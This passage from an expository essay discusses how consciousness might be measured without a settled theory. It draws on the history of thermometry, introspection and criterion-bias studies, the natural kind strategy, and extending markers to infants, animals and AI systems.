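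A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint that each workman marked thermometers by a private standard. Makers later relied on the freezing and boiling points of water. But to be sure that water always boils at the same temperature, they seemed to need a thermometer they already trusted.

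The choice of liquid raised the problem again. Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on several thermometers and divides the space between evenly. According to figures from Chang in the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26. They agree at 0 and 100 only because the maker marked them there. The best liquid would expand evenly as temperature rises, but Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that finding it seems to require the scale the liquid was supposed to provide.

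The nineteenth-century French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress in measuring temperature without a starting point he could be certain of. In Chang's account, he tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Two mercury thermometers that gave different readings for the same oven could not both be right, so Regnault had a reason to prefer air thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. Their agreement did not prove that they were right.

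Researchers can test a neural metric for the same kind of consistency without a theory of consciousness. PCI passes this test in healthy people, since its value doesn't change significantly with the site of the pulse. Failing would cast doubt on a metric, but a metric that passes might still be measuring the health of the cortex.

### Must the model be a theory of consciousness?

Pradhan (2025) argues in *On the measurability of consciousness* that measurement always requires a scientific model of the thing being measured. Pradhan's example is a car's speedometer, which detects how fast a wheel is turning. Calculating the car's speed requires a formula that multiplies the turning rate by the wheel's circumference. If the wheel has a circumference of 2 metres and turns ten times a second, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second.

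Besides a model, Pradhan lists five requirements: a check that the signal comes from the right object, a sensor, a way to infer the hidden state from the signal, someone or something able to interpret the result, and a reference for calibration. Michel makes a similar point about models by distinguishing an indication, such as the height of a column of mercury, from a measurement outcome, such as a temperature. A PCI of 0.45 is only an indication until someone connects it with consciousness.

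This is right, but Pradhan then looks to theories of consciousness to supply the model, and the speedometer suggests that this is unnecessary. Its formula relates a wheel's rotation to speed along the road and does not depend on a theory of what motion is. Two physicists who disagree about whether space exists independently of the things in it can use the same speedometer. Similarly, people who thought heat was a fluid and people who thought it was the motion of particles could both use thermometers. A doctor who uses PCI also needs a model, but it could be a claim that supporters of rival theories can accept, such as the claim that, in human adults, a pulse produces a response this complex only when the person is conscious.

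Pradhan thinks nobody can yet measure whether a robot is capable of consciousness, because no theory provides a mathematical model of subjective experience. No theory models subjective experience in people either, yet Pradhan considers it feasible to measure whether a person is conscious at a given moment. The difference is that we already assume people can be conscious, and researchers can check measurements against what people say.

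A modest model may not show how to correct a measure when conditions change. If the driver fits tyres with a circumference of 2.2 metres, the speedometer will still show 72 when the car is doing about 79. To correct the reading, the driver needs to know the formula, not just that the dial used to be right. A brain injury may similarly change how a signal relates to consciousness. Physiology may help interpret the signal, as with the periods of silence in injured cortex, but whether a person can still have experiences during those periods is partly a question about consciousness.

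### Matching the ordinary signs

The correlational strategy is to trust a measure because it agrees with ordinary signs of consciousness, such as report and voluntary behaviour. It uses the most modest model. Bayne and Shea have two objections to this strategy.

The ordinary signs of consciousness are missing in many of the cases where we need a measure. Newborns and patients in a vegetative state cannot report anything, and it is unclear how much voluntary control they have. A thermometer doesn't need to be validated again for every pan of soup because soup is unlikely to affect its accuracy, but a brain injury may well affect the accuracy of a metric. PCI's benchmark group included some people with brain injuries, which made it more like the patients who need the test, but even those people differ from the patients, at least in being able to report.

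The ordinary signs of consciousness are fallible, and we want a new measure to correct them. Bayne and Shea also object that the correlational strategy can never justify such corrections. Suppose the ordinary signs are wrong about 5 people in 100. A perfect metric would match the signs for only the other 95 and so appear 95% accurate, while a metric that repeated all five mistakes would appear perfect.

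This objection is decisive if researchers treat the ordinary signs as a single standard, but the signs sometimes disagree. When a volunteer who was unresponsive under ketamine later describes a vivid experience, researchers treat the report as the more reliable sign. If PCI was high throughout, it matched the report, which is a reason to trust PCI over unresponsiveness.

But that reasoning does not show that PCI should ever overrule a report, and an unresponsive patient may never give one. Bayne and Shea quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubts that any measure can escape this limit. He thinks the primary criterion for consciousness will always be the function researchers started with, such as verbal report.

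### Can anyone detect an error of introspection?

If reports are the final test of a measure, it matters whether they can be wrong and whether anyone could tell. People produce reports by introspection, or attending to their own experience. Irvine (2012), in *Old problems with new measures in the science of consciousness*, argues that researchers have no clear way to establish when introspection has gone wrong. They would need another method to compare it with, but they regard introspection as the only way to investigate experience. Without a comparison, they can't dismiss even an extreme bias as a mistake.

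Michel also quotes a later argument by Irvine that researchers tend to ignore introspection when it disagrees with other evidence, so it adds little when it agrees. On this view, introspective reports cannot settle any of the field's long-running disputes.

Michel replies that a procedure doesn't have to be accurate to help correct another. One fallible procedure measures how well people can detect or distinguish stimuli. We have some reason to trust it because the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. If a person presses a button whenever a large picture of a squirrel appears for three seconds, we have little reason to doubt that the person is conscious of the squirrel. In another, people report how clearly they saw something or how confident they are. We have some reason to trust these reports because people can usually tell whether they are conscious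 of something.

Each procedure can reveal faults in the other. If people's ratings bore no relation to their performance, even with the squirrels, researchers should suspect the ratings. But people with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex, can often locate or identify things they say they cannot see. Michel takes their denials as a reason to distrust performance in this case. A rating procedure that matched performance in easy cases and also gave the right answer about blindsight would improve on performance alone, the way thermoscopes improved on touch.

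Researchers can also calibrate a procedure by modelling how it works. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has called introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", which suggests that researchers are unlikely to model it soon. Michel answers that they need to model only systematic errors. Random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, largely cancel out over many trials.

Michel's example is a 2010 experiment by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan. People judged whether a briefly displayed string of letters was a word, and then bet either £5 or 50 pence that they were right. The size of the bet was supposed to indicate whether they had consciously seen the letters, but someone who hates losing money might bet low even after seeing them clearly. Fleming and Dolan calculated how people with and without this aversion would bet at each level of accuracy. The actual bets closely matched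 the predictions for loss-averse people. Other researchers then developed versions in which nobody could lose money.

This correction did not require a theory of consciousness. In the terms of Michel's other paper, though, it did more to improve the procedure's accuracy than to establish its validity. It showed that bets are a distorted sign of confidence and how to reduce the distortion, but it did not show whether confidence is a good sign of consciousness.

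### Were the other measures derived from introspection?

In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam (2025) agrees with Michel that researchers can detect introspective errors, but thinks Michel's argument leaves two worries unanswered. One, which he calls the primacy worry, is that we may believe good perceptual performance indicates consciousness only because we have noticed, in our own case, that we can use information about the things we consciously see. If so, the case for using performance measures rests on introspection, and it is hard to see how they could show that introspection is wrong. Morten Overgaard and Kristian Sandberg have argued that such measures cannot be more precise than the introspective reports they depend on.

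Mckilliam argues that the thermometer case doesn't help here. When lukewarm water feels both hot and cold, the sensations contradict each other, so we know that something is wrong without consulting an instrument. People with blindsight, by contrast, consistently say that they see nothing, and the question is whether their performance alone could show that they are mistaken.

The water example also relies on the fact that a bucket of water usually has a single temperature. Researchers compare reports from different people and trials, and the experiences themselves may differ. If one person reports vivid mental images and another reports none, both may be right.

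Overgaard and Sandberg's claim seems too strong. A hundred reports, each with a small chance of a random error, can reveal a pattern that is more trustworthy than any one of them. A metric based on that pattern could give us good reason to reject a single odd report. But it could not correct a mistake that everyone makes, so the primacy worry is strongest for shared errors. If people generally failed to notice very faint experiences, for example, a metric validated against their reports would classify a brain with only faint experiences as unconscious. That error would be especially serious for patients whose experience may be faint.

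Mckilliam also worries that it may be arbitrary to favour either performance or introspection when they conflict. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no other evidence, you should suspend judgement. Perhaps researchers should do the same. They clearly don't need to in some cases, such as Anton syndrome. People with this condition have severe visual deficits, caused by damage at the back of the brain, but they insist that they can see and make up details of their surroundings, so nobody accepts their reports. Blindsight is much less clear, since some researchers regard it as unconscious vision and others as degraded conscious vision that the person does not acknowledge.

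According to Mckilliam, the side researchers take is likely to depend on which theory of consciousness they already find attractive. If so, validating a measure can depend on a theory even when nobody used one to derive the measure. Mckilliam proposes preferring the verdict that best explains all the evidence, an approach that treats consciousness as a natural kind.

### Changing what people call "seen"

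Reports can distort a neural measure even if introspection is accurate. Someone who glimpses a faint stimulus has to decide whether the glimpse was enough to count as seeing it. Their response criterion is the strength of signal they require before saying "seen". A low criterion is called liberal, and a high one conservative.

Suppose a stimulus appears ten times and produces brain signals of strength 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A liberal observer says "seen" for strengths of 4 or more, and a conservative observer for strengths of 8 or more.

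| | Liberal observer | Conservative observer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials called "seen" | 7 | 3 |
| Average strength of "seen" trials | 7 | 9 |
| Average strength of "unseen" trials | 2 | 4 |
| Average strength of all trials | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The signals are the same for both observers. But if a researcher sorts the trials by what the observers said, the conservative observer appears to have stronger brain activity in both conscious and unconscious perception. The difference comes from the trials with strengths from 4 to 7, which are the weakest that the liberal observer calls "seen" and the strongest that the conservative observer calls "unseen".

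Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, demonstrated this effect first in simulations. They generated 10,000 random trials, made up of noise either alone or with a signal added, and sorted them using a liberal or a conservative criterion. They then calculated how easily one could tell the sorted signal trials from noise, using the formula

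AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here d is the gap between the average signal trial and the average noise trial, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (not the Φ of IIT). AUC is 0.5 when the two kinds of trial can be told apart only at chance level and 1 when they can be told apart perfectly. A gap of one standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.76, and a gap of two gives about 0.92. When the two criteria were equally far from the average signal, on opposite sides, the conservative one gave a higher AUC for both "seen" and "unseen" trials.

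The team then looked for the effect in EEG. In one experiment, 16 people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button whenever they noticed a square, which appeared for 40 milliseconds. In some blocks, each missed square led to an unpleasant tone and a loss of 3 cents from a promised bonus, which encouraged a liberal criterion. In the others, each false report led to the tone and a loss of 10 cents, which encouraged a conservative criterion.

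The penalties shifted the criterion as intended. A standard measure of the criterion, which is zero for an unbiased observer and positive for a conservative one, averaged −0.30 in the liberal blocks and 0.73 in the conservative blocks. Sensitivity (d′) differed much less, at 2.12 and 2.39. An observer with these average values would report about 91% of the squares in the liberal blocks and 68% in the conservative ones, and would falsely report a square on about 22% and 3% of the trials without one.

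In the other experiment, 26 people rated each trial on the PAS. The researchers told them to keep rating what they experienced, whatever the penalties, and counted any rating above "no experience" as "seen". The criterion still shifted from −0.59 to 0.60.

To measure the brain's response, Fahrenfort and colleagues trained a program to tell from the EEG whether a square had appeared. They tested it at 137, 266 and 430 milliseconds after the square was due, using data from people it had not been trained on. When they sorted the trials into "seen" and "unseen", the program did better under the conservative criterion at 266 and 430 milliseconds, but not at 137. When they left the trials unsorted, the criterion made no significant overall difference. The penalties therefore seem to have changed which trials went into which group, rather than how the brain responded to the squares.

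The effect appeared in the "unseen" trials of the button experiment but in the "seen" trials of the PAS experiment. Further simulations suggest this happened because the squares were easier to detect in the button experiment. When people detect most of the squares, the few "unseen" trials lie mainly just below the criterion, so their average shifts almost as much as the criterion does. When squares are harder to detect, a criterion shift has more effect on the "seen" trials. Two laboratories could therefore get different results for conscious and unconscious perception partly because one used fainter stimuli or had more cautious participants.

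The penalties might have changed what people experienced as well as what they said. In a survey that Fahrenfort and colleagues cite, roughly two-thirds of consciousness researchers did not think that criterion shifts caused by payoffs involve a change in conscious perception. The analysis of unsorted trials is better evidence against such a change than the survey, though it cannot rule out a small change in experience.

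Sandberg and Overgaard, who have both worked on the PAS, object to the instructions. The researchers told participants to choose the lowest rating only if they were completely convinced that no square had appeared. That sounds like a question about the screen rather than about experience, and researchers using the PAS do not normally give this instruction or impose penalties. The objection is fair, but it applies only to the PAS experiment. Fahrenfort and colleagues reply that criteria also shift with ordinary factors such as how often a stimulus appears, how visible it is and how the task is worded.

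The study concerned brief visual stimuli, but a similar problem could arise with global states. A sleeper who wakes with only a vague trace of a dream has to decide whether to call it an experience. If cautious sleepers say no, researchers will put some conscious cases in the unconscious group. They might then set a metric's cut-off too high and miss conscious patients.

Researchers have tried to design tasks that do not depend on a person's criterion for how much counts as "seen". In one by Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau, people view two intervals, only one of which contains a striped pattern. They guess the direction of the stripes in both and bet on the guess they think is more likely to be right. Michel counts this as progress in calibration. Fahrenfort and colleagues point out that the bet seems equivalent to an ordinary performance task, in which a person picks the interval that contained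 the pattern. The design may have removed criterion bias only by no longer asking people about their experience.

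## Can markers of consciousness validate one another without a theory?

Bayne and Shea think consciousness researchers could get from unreliable signs to a trustworthy test without first agreeing on a theory, as medicine did with hepatitis. Doctors long had to diagnose hepatitis from yellow skin, fever, the patient's history and what they could feel by pressing on the abdomen. These signs were unreliable and doctors had nothing better to check them against, but blood tests can now correct a diagnosis based on them. Bayne and Shea call their approach the natural kind strategy, and first proposed it in 2010 for patients in a vegetative state.

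### From symptoms to a virus

Hepatitis researchers began by looking at which features occurred together. One form spread in outbreaks whose pattern suggested that people were swallowing something infectious. Another took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission, though researchers later connected it with blood transfusions. They then looked for the cause of each form and found different viruses. Today's tests detect the viruses, so a doctor can tell someone with yellow skin that they don't have viral hepatitis, or someone who feels well that they do.

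A test that doctors trusted only because it agreed with yellow skin could not have done this. When the virus test and skin color disagree, doctors can trust the test because the virus explains why the signs usually occur together. The correlational strategy gives researchers no such reason to trust a new measure over the old ones.

For consciousness, the list of signs would start with verbal report, voluntary action and memory of events. Researchers would add other abilities that seem to go with experience, such as learning that one stimulus predicts another. They would then check whether these abilities come and go together when a person falls asleep, has an anaesthetic or sees a picture too briefly to notice it. If so, they would look for the cause, which might be a way of processing information, a physical property of how neurons interact, or anatomy. For example, a stroke can remove several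 abilities at once because one artery supplied all the areas responsible. A cluster caused by anatomy would be a poor guide to consciousness in a patient with a different injury.

### Tests that correct one another

Negro and Mudrik turn the strategy into a procedure for validating tests, building on the 2024 paper by Bayne and colleagues:

1. Run several tests on people about whom nearly everyone agrees, such as responsive adults and the same adults under anaesthesia.
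2. Compare the results to see which tests go together. Those that do give a first description of the properties that consciousness seems to sustain.
3. Run the same tests on a less certain group, such as patients with disorders of consciousness.
4. Give more weight to tests that agree with the others in the new group and less to those that don't, and revise the list of properties, including for the first group.
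5. Repeat with groups that are less and less like the first.

Ordinary signs such as report matter most at the beginning, but Bayne and colleagues regard them as later "open to revision following discoveries about the underlying natural kind". The results would eventually be weighted to give a probability that a particular patient is conscious. Following a command might count for more than a change in sniffing. Negro and Mudrik leave the formula for later research, and point out that a probability of 0.6 would describe our uncertainty, not a patient who is 60% conscious.

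The procedure relies on intuition only in clear cases. If label-makers pass a test for consciousness, researchers can discard the test. But if a houseplant passes several tests that have worked well in people, anyone who rejects the tests because plants can't be conscious is assuming the answer. Irvine similarly rejected a test of whether an animal will put up with something harmful for a reward. A nematode worm passes, and Irvine concluded that the test is invalid because the worm is too simple to be conscious. That may be right, but researchers can't learn anything new from a test if they reject it whenever the result surprises them.

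The fourth step can mislead, because agreement is good evidence only if the tests don't share the same faults. Suppose four of five tests use sounds, and an injury has left a patient deaf but conscious. The four would agree in finding no sign of consciousness, and a researcher who simply counted agreements would lose confidence in the fifth, which was right. Asking why the four agreed could reveal the deafness. Researchers therefore have to look for causes while they compare results, as those studying hepatitis did.

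### Can the method catch a mistaken report?

Mckilliam uses natural kind reasoning to answer the primacy worry, that a measure derived from introspection can't correct introspection. Suppose you dip a hand in one bucket of water and then in another, and the second feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations are consistent with each other, since two buckets can differ in temperature. But sensations of warmth and thermometer readings usually agree, and the best explanation is that temperature causes both. If you find nothing wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation of this disagreement is that your sensations were wrong. A thermometer can therefore correct touch, even though people first trusted thermometers because their readings agreed with touch.

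Mckilliam applies this reasoning to mental imagery. Most people say picturing their house is a little like seeing it, but people with aphantasia say they have no mental images. The usual measure is a questionnaire in which people imagine various scenes and rate how vivid each image is. There used to be serious doubts about whether the ratings meant anything, because two people with the same experience might describe it differently.

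Since 2018, researchers have found several physical effects that go with the ratings. When one eye is shown green lines and the other red ones, people see the two patterns alternately, and imagining the green lines beforehand makes people more likely to see them first. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia. Frightening stories also made people with aphantasia sweat less than others, though frightening pictures affected them about as much as anyone else. Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an imagined object much as they do to that of a real one, but the pupils of people with aphantasia don't respond to imagined brightness.

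Someone who reports vivid images but shows none of these effects may be mistaken about their own experience. The effects might instead have nothing to do with imagery, but that would leave their correlation with other people's reports unexplained. The experiments might also have gone wrong, but this is less plausible if nobody can find a fault. The less plausible these alternatives become, the more likely it is that the person is mistaken.

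The opposite case, in which someone denies having images but shows all three effects, is harder because the person might be mistaken or might have unconscious imagery. There is some evidence that such imagery exists. In one experiment, people who tried *not* to imagine a red apple were still more likely to see red first. Mckilliam suggests looking for a distinct group of people whose imagery is only ever unconscious. If a thorough search finds no cognitive or brain differences that distinguish such a group, the best explanation is that the person is mistaken. If the group exists, researchers can check whether the person belongs to it.

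This answers the primacy worry for people who claim to have images, but less convincingly for people who deny having them. Suppose researchers find that the brains of some people who deny having images differ from those of people who report them. The two groups might differ in whether they experience images, or only in whether they notice and report them. Mckilliam's method would need further evidence to decide between these possibilities, and theorists disagree partly about what counts as good evidence. The same difficulty arises with an unresponsive patient who has many of the neural signs of consciousness.

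The evidence about imagery is also less clear than the evidence about viruses. People who rate their imagery low, like everyone else, take longer to mentally rotate a shape the further they have to turn it. They may do this without images, but that explanation was offered after the fact.

### What the strategy assumes

The natural kind strategy assumes that the signs of consciousness go together for a common reason but doesn't specify the reason. A workspace theorist can expect the reason to be broadcasting, and a supporter of recurrent processing theory can expect it to be feedback. Bayne and Shea therefore class the strategy as theory-light in Birch's scheme. It isn't theory-neutral in Birch's sense, because the assumption is a substantive claim about consciousness.

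A natural kind needn't have a single essence like the atomic number of gold. Bayne and Shea count biological species as natural kinds, and members of a species share features because they descend from common ancestors. Bayne and Shea also allow for borderline cases, so there may be no definite answer about whether some patients are conscious. Even dualists, who think consciousness is not physical, can use the strategy if they accept that some physical property reliably accompanies experience.

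One objection is that "conscious" doesn't work like "water". People used "water" for whatever the stuff in rivers was, and chemists discovered that it was H₂O. But according to the philosopher Peter Carruthers, "pain" means just the feeling itself, not some hidden cause of it. Bayne and Shea reply that the feeling could itself turn out to be a natural kind, whatever people had in mind when they named it. Similarly, someone could point to an animal, meaning only "that thing there", and still have picked out a hedgehog.

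Irvine's 2013 book *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* raises a more serious objection, arguing that no natural kind corresponds to the word "consciousness". Bayne and Shea accept that the strategy would fail if this were true, but they regard the question as open. They could add that pursuing the strategy is a way to find out. If researchers kept finding that report, memory, learning and voluntary control occurred without one another, in every combination, they would have evidence for Irvine's view.

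The more likely result is somewhere in between, with several overlapping clusters. In *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (2022), Taylor compares this possibility to jade, which looks like one kind of stone but is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. A word can still be useful in science without naming a single kind, and Taylor gives "hardness" in materials science as a possible example. But if consciousness is like jade, a test for one of its forms might miss the other.

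### Does it matter where researchers start?

The philosopher Ian Phillips objects that researchers who start with different signs of consciousness may end up with different clusters. Some trust what people say they saw, while others trust how well people can tell stimuli apart. In blindsight the two measures give different results, so choosing between them affects from the outset which cases count as conscious.

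Bayne and Shea reply that the disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the vast majority of theorists accept that report, intentional behaviour and memory of events all involve consciousness. They also expect the starting point to matter less as the list of signs grows, because different groups should converge on the same underlying kind if there is one. They admit nobody can guarantee this in advance.

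Mckilliam takes the worry more seriously in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), using an analogy that comes from Hasok Chang. Newton's method is a way of finding where a curve crosses zero. It starts from a guess *x* and replaces it with a better one:

new *x* = *x* − f(*x*)/f′(*x*)

Here f(*x*) is the height of the curve and f′(*x*) is its slope. For the curve f(*x*) = *x*² − 4, the slope is 2*x*. Someone who starts at 1 gets 2.5, then 2.05, and soon arrives at 2. Someone who starts at 3 also arrives at 2, so these two end up agreeing. But someone who starts at −1 gets −2.5, then −2.05, and arrives at −2. All three follow the rule correctly, but they don't all reach the same answer because the curve crosses zero at both 2 and −2.

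The brain may similarly contain more than one cluster near what we call consciousness. Researchers who start by trusting reports might arrive at broadcasting or self-monitoring, while those who start by trusting performance might arrive at perceptual processing. Repeating the procedure would then make each group more confident without bringing their views closer. Mckilliam thinks researchers may agree more than they seem to about starting with introspection, but calls this speculative.

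Taylor shows that the strategy could go wrong even if everyone agreed on the starting list, because the list might leave out some signs of consciousness. In one experiment, people briefly see a word such as HOSPITAL, then have to complete the letters HOS with any word except HOSPITAL. Researchers usually take success to show that the person consciously saw HOSPITAL, and failure to show that they didn't. But people might consciously see the word and still use it because they aren't confident that it was the one shown. The finding that people succeed more often when researchers offer them money supports this explanation. In such cases, the failure would result from conscious perception, but researchers would have left it off the list.

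Suppose that consciousness, like jade, has two forms. The global workspace produces one, and feedback within the visual areas produces the other. All the signs on the list come from the workspace. Researchers trace these signs to the workspace and conclude that it is the basis of consciousness. They then look for further signs only among the workspace's effects, so they never discover the second form. They have followed the procedure correctly and reached the wrong answer.

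Including every possible sign would not help, because some would be unrelated to consciousness and could lead researchers to a cluster that isn't conscious. Taylor concludes that choosing the signs is "far from theory-neutral".

This is a real limit, but the second form would escape notice completely only if it were quite separate from the first. If feedback in the visual areas supplies the workspace with information, researchers who traced the causes of a report would find it. They might not know whether to call it conscious, but they would have a second candidate. Taylor's argument also applies to the correlational strategy, which depends even more heavily on the starting list. For patients, the main risk is that a test misses some who are conscious, so a doctor should be slower to trust a negative result than a positive one.

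### Consciousness or just a strong signal?

Many proposed signs of consciousness are abilities that consciousness supposedly makes possible. Michel challenges this assumption in *Consciousness Doesn't Do That* (2026), partly by arguing that researchers have confused the effects of consciousness with those of signal strength. Signal strength is how easily a person can discriminate a stimulus. It is high for a sudden loud noise and low for a faint pattern that appears for a tenth of a second. People are more likely to be conscious of strong signals, but strong signals may also produce more learning for some reason other than consciousness.

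To see how this could mislead, suppose people learn from 80% of strong signals and 10% of weak ones, whether or not they are conscious of the signals.

| | Strong signals | Weak signals | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious trials | 90, with learning on 72 | 20, with learning on 2 | 110, with learning on 74 (67%) |
| Unconscious trials | 10, with learning on 8 | 80, with learning on 8 | 90, with learning on 16 (18%) |

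Consciousness makes no difference to learning in this example, although the last column alone would suggest that it helps greatly. The natural remedy is to compare conscious and unconscious trials with equally strong signals. Hakwan Lau has also stressed this, but few researchers have done it. If Michel is right, much of the evidence for signs such as trace conditioning is unsound, including evidence that Birch uses for his theory-light approach.

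Schwitzgebel objects to the remedy in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* If signal strength is part of consciousness, then holding it constant removes some of what researchers want to study. That would be like testing whether height helps at basketball by comparing only people with equally long bones. Michel and Lau reply that consciousness and signal strength can't be the same thing because they don't always vary together in blindsight.

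But height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. Comparing the same players in the morning and the evening would hold bone length constant, but it would remove almost all the variation in height. Schwitzgebel concludes that two things can be separable even though one is a component of the other.

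Whether signal strength is a component of consciousness depends on the theory. If global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) is true, and the workspace makes contents available for uses that include discriminating a stimulus, then signal strength is part of being conscious and researchers shouldn't hold it constant. If GNWT is false, perhaps researchers should hold it constant. Schwitzgebel points out that it would therefore be circular to use experiments that hold signal strength constant as evidence against GNWT.

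This reply weakens Michel's challenge but doesn't restore the evidence for the signs, because it shows only that an experiment without the control may be sound. The dispute matters for anyone hoping to avoid theory, because it concerns an ordinary decision about experimental design that people with different theories have reason to make differently.

The challenge is weaker against metrics such as PCI, because signal strength is a property of a perceived stimulus, while PCI concerns global states and doesn't depend on perceiving a stimulus. Separating consciousness from the health of the cortex is a similar problem, but at least partly a physiological one.

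### Giving up the search for one theory

Bayne and Shea hope to trace the signs to a common cause. Ludwig, in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* (2025), thinks there may not be one. Ludwig argues that smelling petrol, planning a holiday and being severely depressed differ so much in structure and function that no single account will cover them all, let alone the experiences of other animals. Ludwig compares a general theory to a screwdriver that fits every screw, and prefers a full toolkit.

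Each marker works for a limited range of cases. A feature is necessary for consciousness if every conscious process has it, and sufficient if no unconscious process does. Ludwig thinks researchers should look for sufficient features. A working heart may be necessary for consciousness in humans, but finding one doesn't show that a patient is conscious. One candidate is combining flashes more than 100 milliseconds apart into a single moving object. Another, suggested by Ned Block's work on infants, is gradually losing interest in a colour that keeps appearing.

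If two markers disagree, a researcher using the natural kind strategy to look for a common cause has to ask which one is wrong, or whether there are two natural kinds. A pluralist can accept both markers, since each may detect a different form of consciousness. This makes pluralism less vulnerable to Taylor's problem, but it also gives the pluralist less reason to revise a marker.

Ludwig argues that claims about necessary features are impossible to verify, because nobody can examine every conscious experience. But claims about sufficient features have the same problem, since nobody can examine every unconscious process either. Ludwig handles this by limiting the scope of each marker, for example to adults with typical brains. Claims about necessary features could be limited in the same way, by saying only that no human adult is conscious without a certain kind of cortical activity.

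Such a claim would help doctors interpret a negative result, which sufficient markers can't do. Pluralism doesn't avoid the problem of validation either. To show that losing interest in a colour never happens unconsciously, researchers must already be able to recognise unconscious processes.

### From adults to infants and other animals

Every approach starts with adults who can report their experiences. In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (2020), Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe two problems with applying the results more widely. First, markers found by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in humans may not distinguish animals that are conscious from animals that never are. A marker may show which of two routes a stimulus took through a person's brain, but an animal may have only one route, and the human comparison doesn't show whether that route is conscious.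 The second problem, which they call the "extrapolation problem", is the difficulty of applying markers from living things to artificial systems.

The local-global test illustrates the difficulty with infants. In adults, the late response to a broken pattern of tones seems to require consciousness, but it also occurs in newborns and perhaps in fetuses after 35 weeks. Bayne has used this as evidence of early consciousness, but accepts in The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* that a response that indicates consciousness in adults might not do so in infants.

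Bayne and Shea have a partial answer. Infants are humans, so it would be strange if they were conscious in one way and later became conscious in another. If researchers knew the common cause of the signs in adults, they could look for it in infants and ignore any signs that infants are too young to show. This seems right, but it supports looking for the cause more than relying on a response like the one to tones, and nobody has yet identified the cause.

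An adult with a brain injury is an easier case than an infant. The patient was a consensus case before the injury, so researchers know that this brain could once support consciousness. They have to find out whether the injury destroyed something essential. To do so, they can compare the patient with people who had similar injuries and later recovered enough to report. This comparison is imperfect, but researchers have nothing like it for infants or octopuses.

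To study consciousness in other animals, researchers need to know which features of human consciousness are essential. Bayne and Shea compare this with nitrogen, which we ordinarily encounter as a gas. Chemists know that being a gas isn't essential to nitrogen, because they know what nitrogen is and can work out that it becomes liquid when cold enough. Similarly, suppose researchers found that certain loops between the thalamus and cortex sustain consciousness in mammals. An octopus has no such loops, but if researchers also knew what the loops do, they could ask whether something in the octopus does the same.

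Mckilliam gives an example that requires less knowledge of the cause. In humans, several abilities seem to depend on consciously perceiving a stimulus, including resisting a response that the stimulus prompts and quickly noticing that a learned pattern no longer holds. An experimenter can switch these abilities off together by masking the stimulus, or showing something else immediately before or after it. If masking switched off the same abilities in fish, this would suggest fish process information in the way that produces experience in us. But Michel's objection applies here too, because masking also weakens the signal.

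Negro and Mudrik propose a stricter rule for such comparisons. The animal and the human must share a structure, not just a few isolated features, and the shared features must either explain consciousness or result from it. Physicists reasoned this way when they used the similarities between sound and water waves to infer that sound is a wave. But Negro and Mudrik don't say how much similarity is enough, so two researchers could apply the rule to the same fish and disagree.

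Deciding how far a marker extends may itself require a theory, and Bayne admits that the marker approach would then collapse into the theory-heavy one. Bayne's compromise is to use the best theories to suggest where a marker is reliable, and to use the markers to help improve the theories. This is a sensible way to do research, but it isn't theory-neutral, and it depends more on the theories the less a subject resembles a human adult.

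### Machines

Artificial systems are the hardest case because they can show signs of consciousness without sharing our biology. Fluent conversation is one of the best signs of consciousness in a person, but few people take it as evidence that ChatGPT or Claude is conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking instead for "indicator properties" derived from computational theories of consciousness. According to Negro and Mudrik's summary, the more of these properties a system has, the more likely it is to be conscious.

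The indicators don't depend on any single theory, but they do depend on computational functionalism, which remains controversial. Researchers using a marker method wouldn't have to assume it, but they would have to find out which human markers matter in a machine. Bayne and Shea think the answer depends on what the common cause in humans is. If it is a way of processing information, researchers could check whether a computer processes information the same way. If it is found only in living things, the natural kind strategy would not settle whether a machine could be conscious in some other way.

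Neural metrics can also behave unexpectedly in machines. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes artificial agents built with components that different theories consider important, such as a workspace and a model of the agent itself. The experimenters removed or restricted some of these components. They also disturbed the agents and calculated a perturbational complexity measure modelled on PCI. The score fell when information had to pass through the narrow workspace, so a feature that GNWT associates with consciousness lowered a score associated with consciousness in humans. The paper states that the agents are not conscious, so the result can't show which of the two is the better guide. It does show that a high complexity score and a workspace needn't occur together in a machine, even if they do in people.

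## What happens when metrics disagree?

Two metrics can both separate wakefulness from deep sleep and still disagree about an unusual brain. When healthy people fall into deep sleep, they stop responding, large slow waves appear in their EEG, and they can no longer think clearly or form memories. A metric that detected only one of these changes would separate the two states as well as a metric that detected consciousness. Testing more healthy sleepers would not tell the two metrics apart, because the changes nearly always happen together.

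Researchers can learn more from cases in which consciousness occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without consciousness. A metric that tracks one of those features instead of consciousness will then give the wrong answer, but researchers can identify the error only if they have another way to tell whether the subject is conscious.

| Case | What is unusual | Grounds for judging consciousness |
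|---|---|---|
| Awake child with Angelman syndrome | Slow waves typical of deep sleep | Behaviour |
| Sleeping child with Dup15q syndrome | Fast activity typical of wakefulness | The assumption that such sleep contains little experience |
| Minimally conscious patient | Slow waves, few responses | Brief signs of awareness at the bedside |
| Volunteer under ketamine anaesthesia | No responses at all | Report of dreams afterwards |
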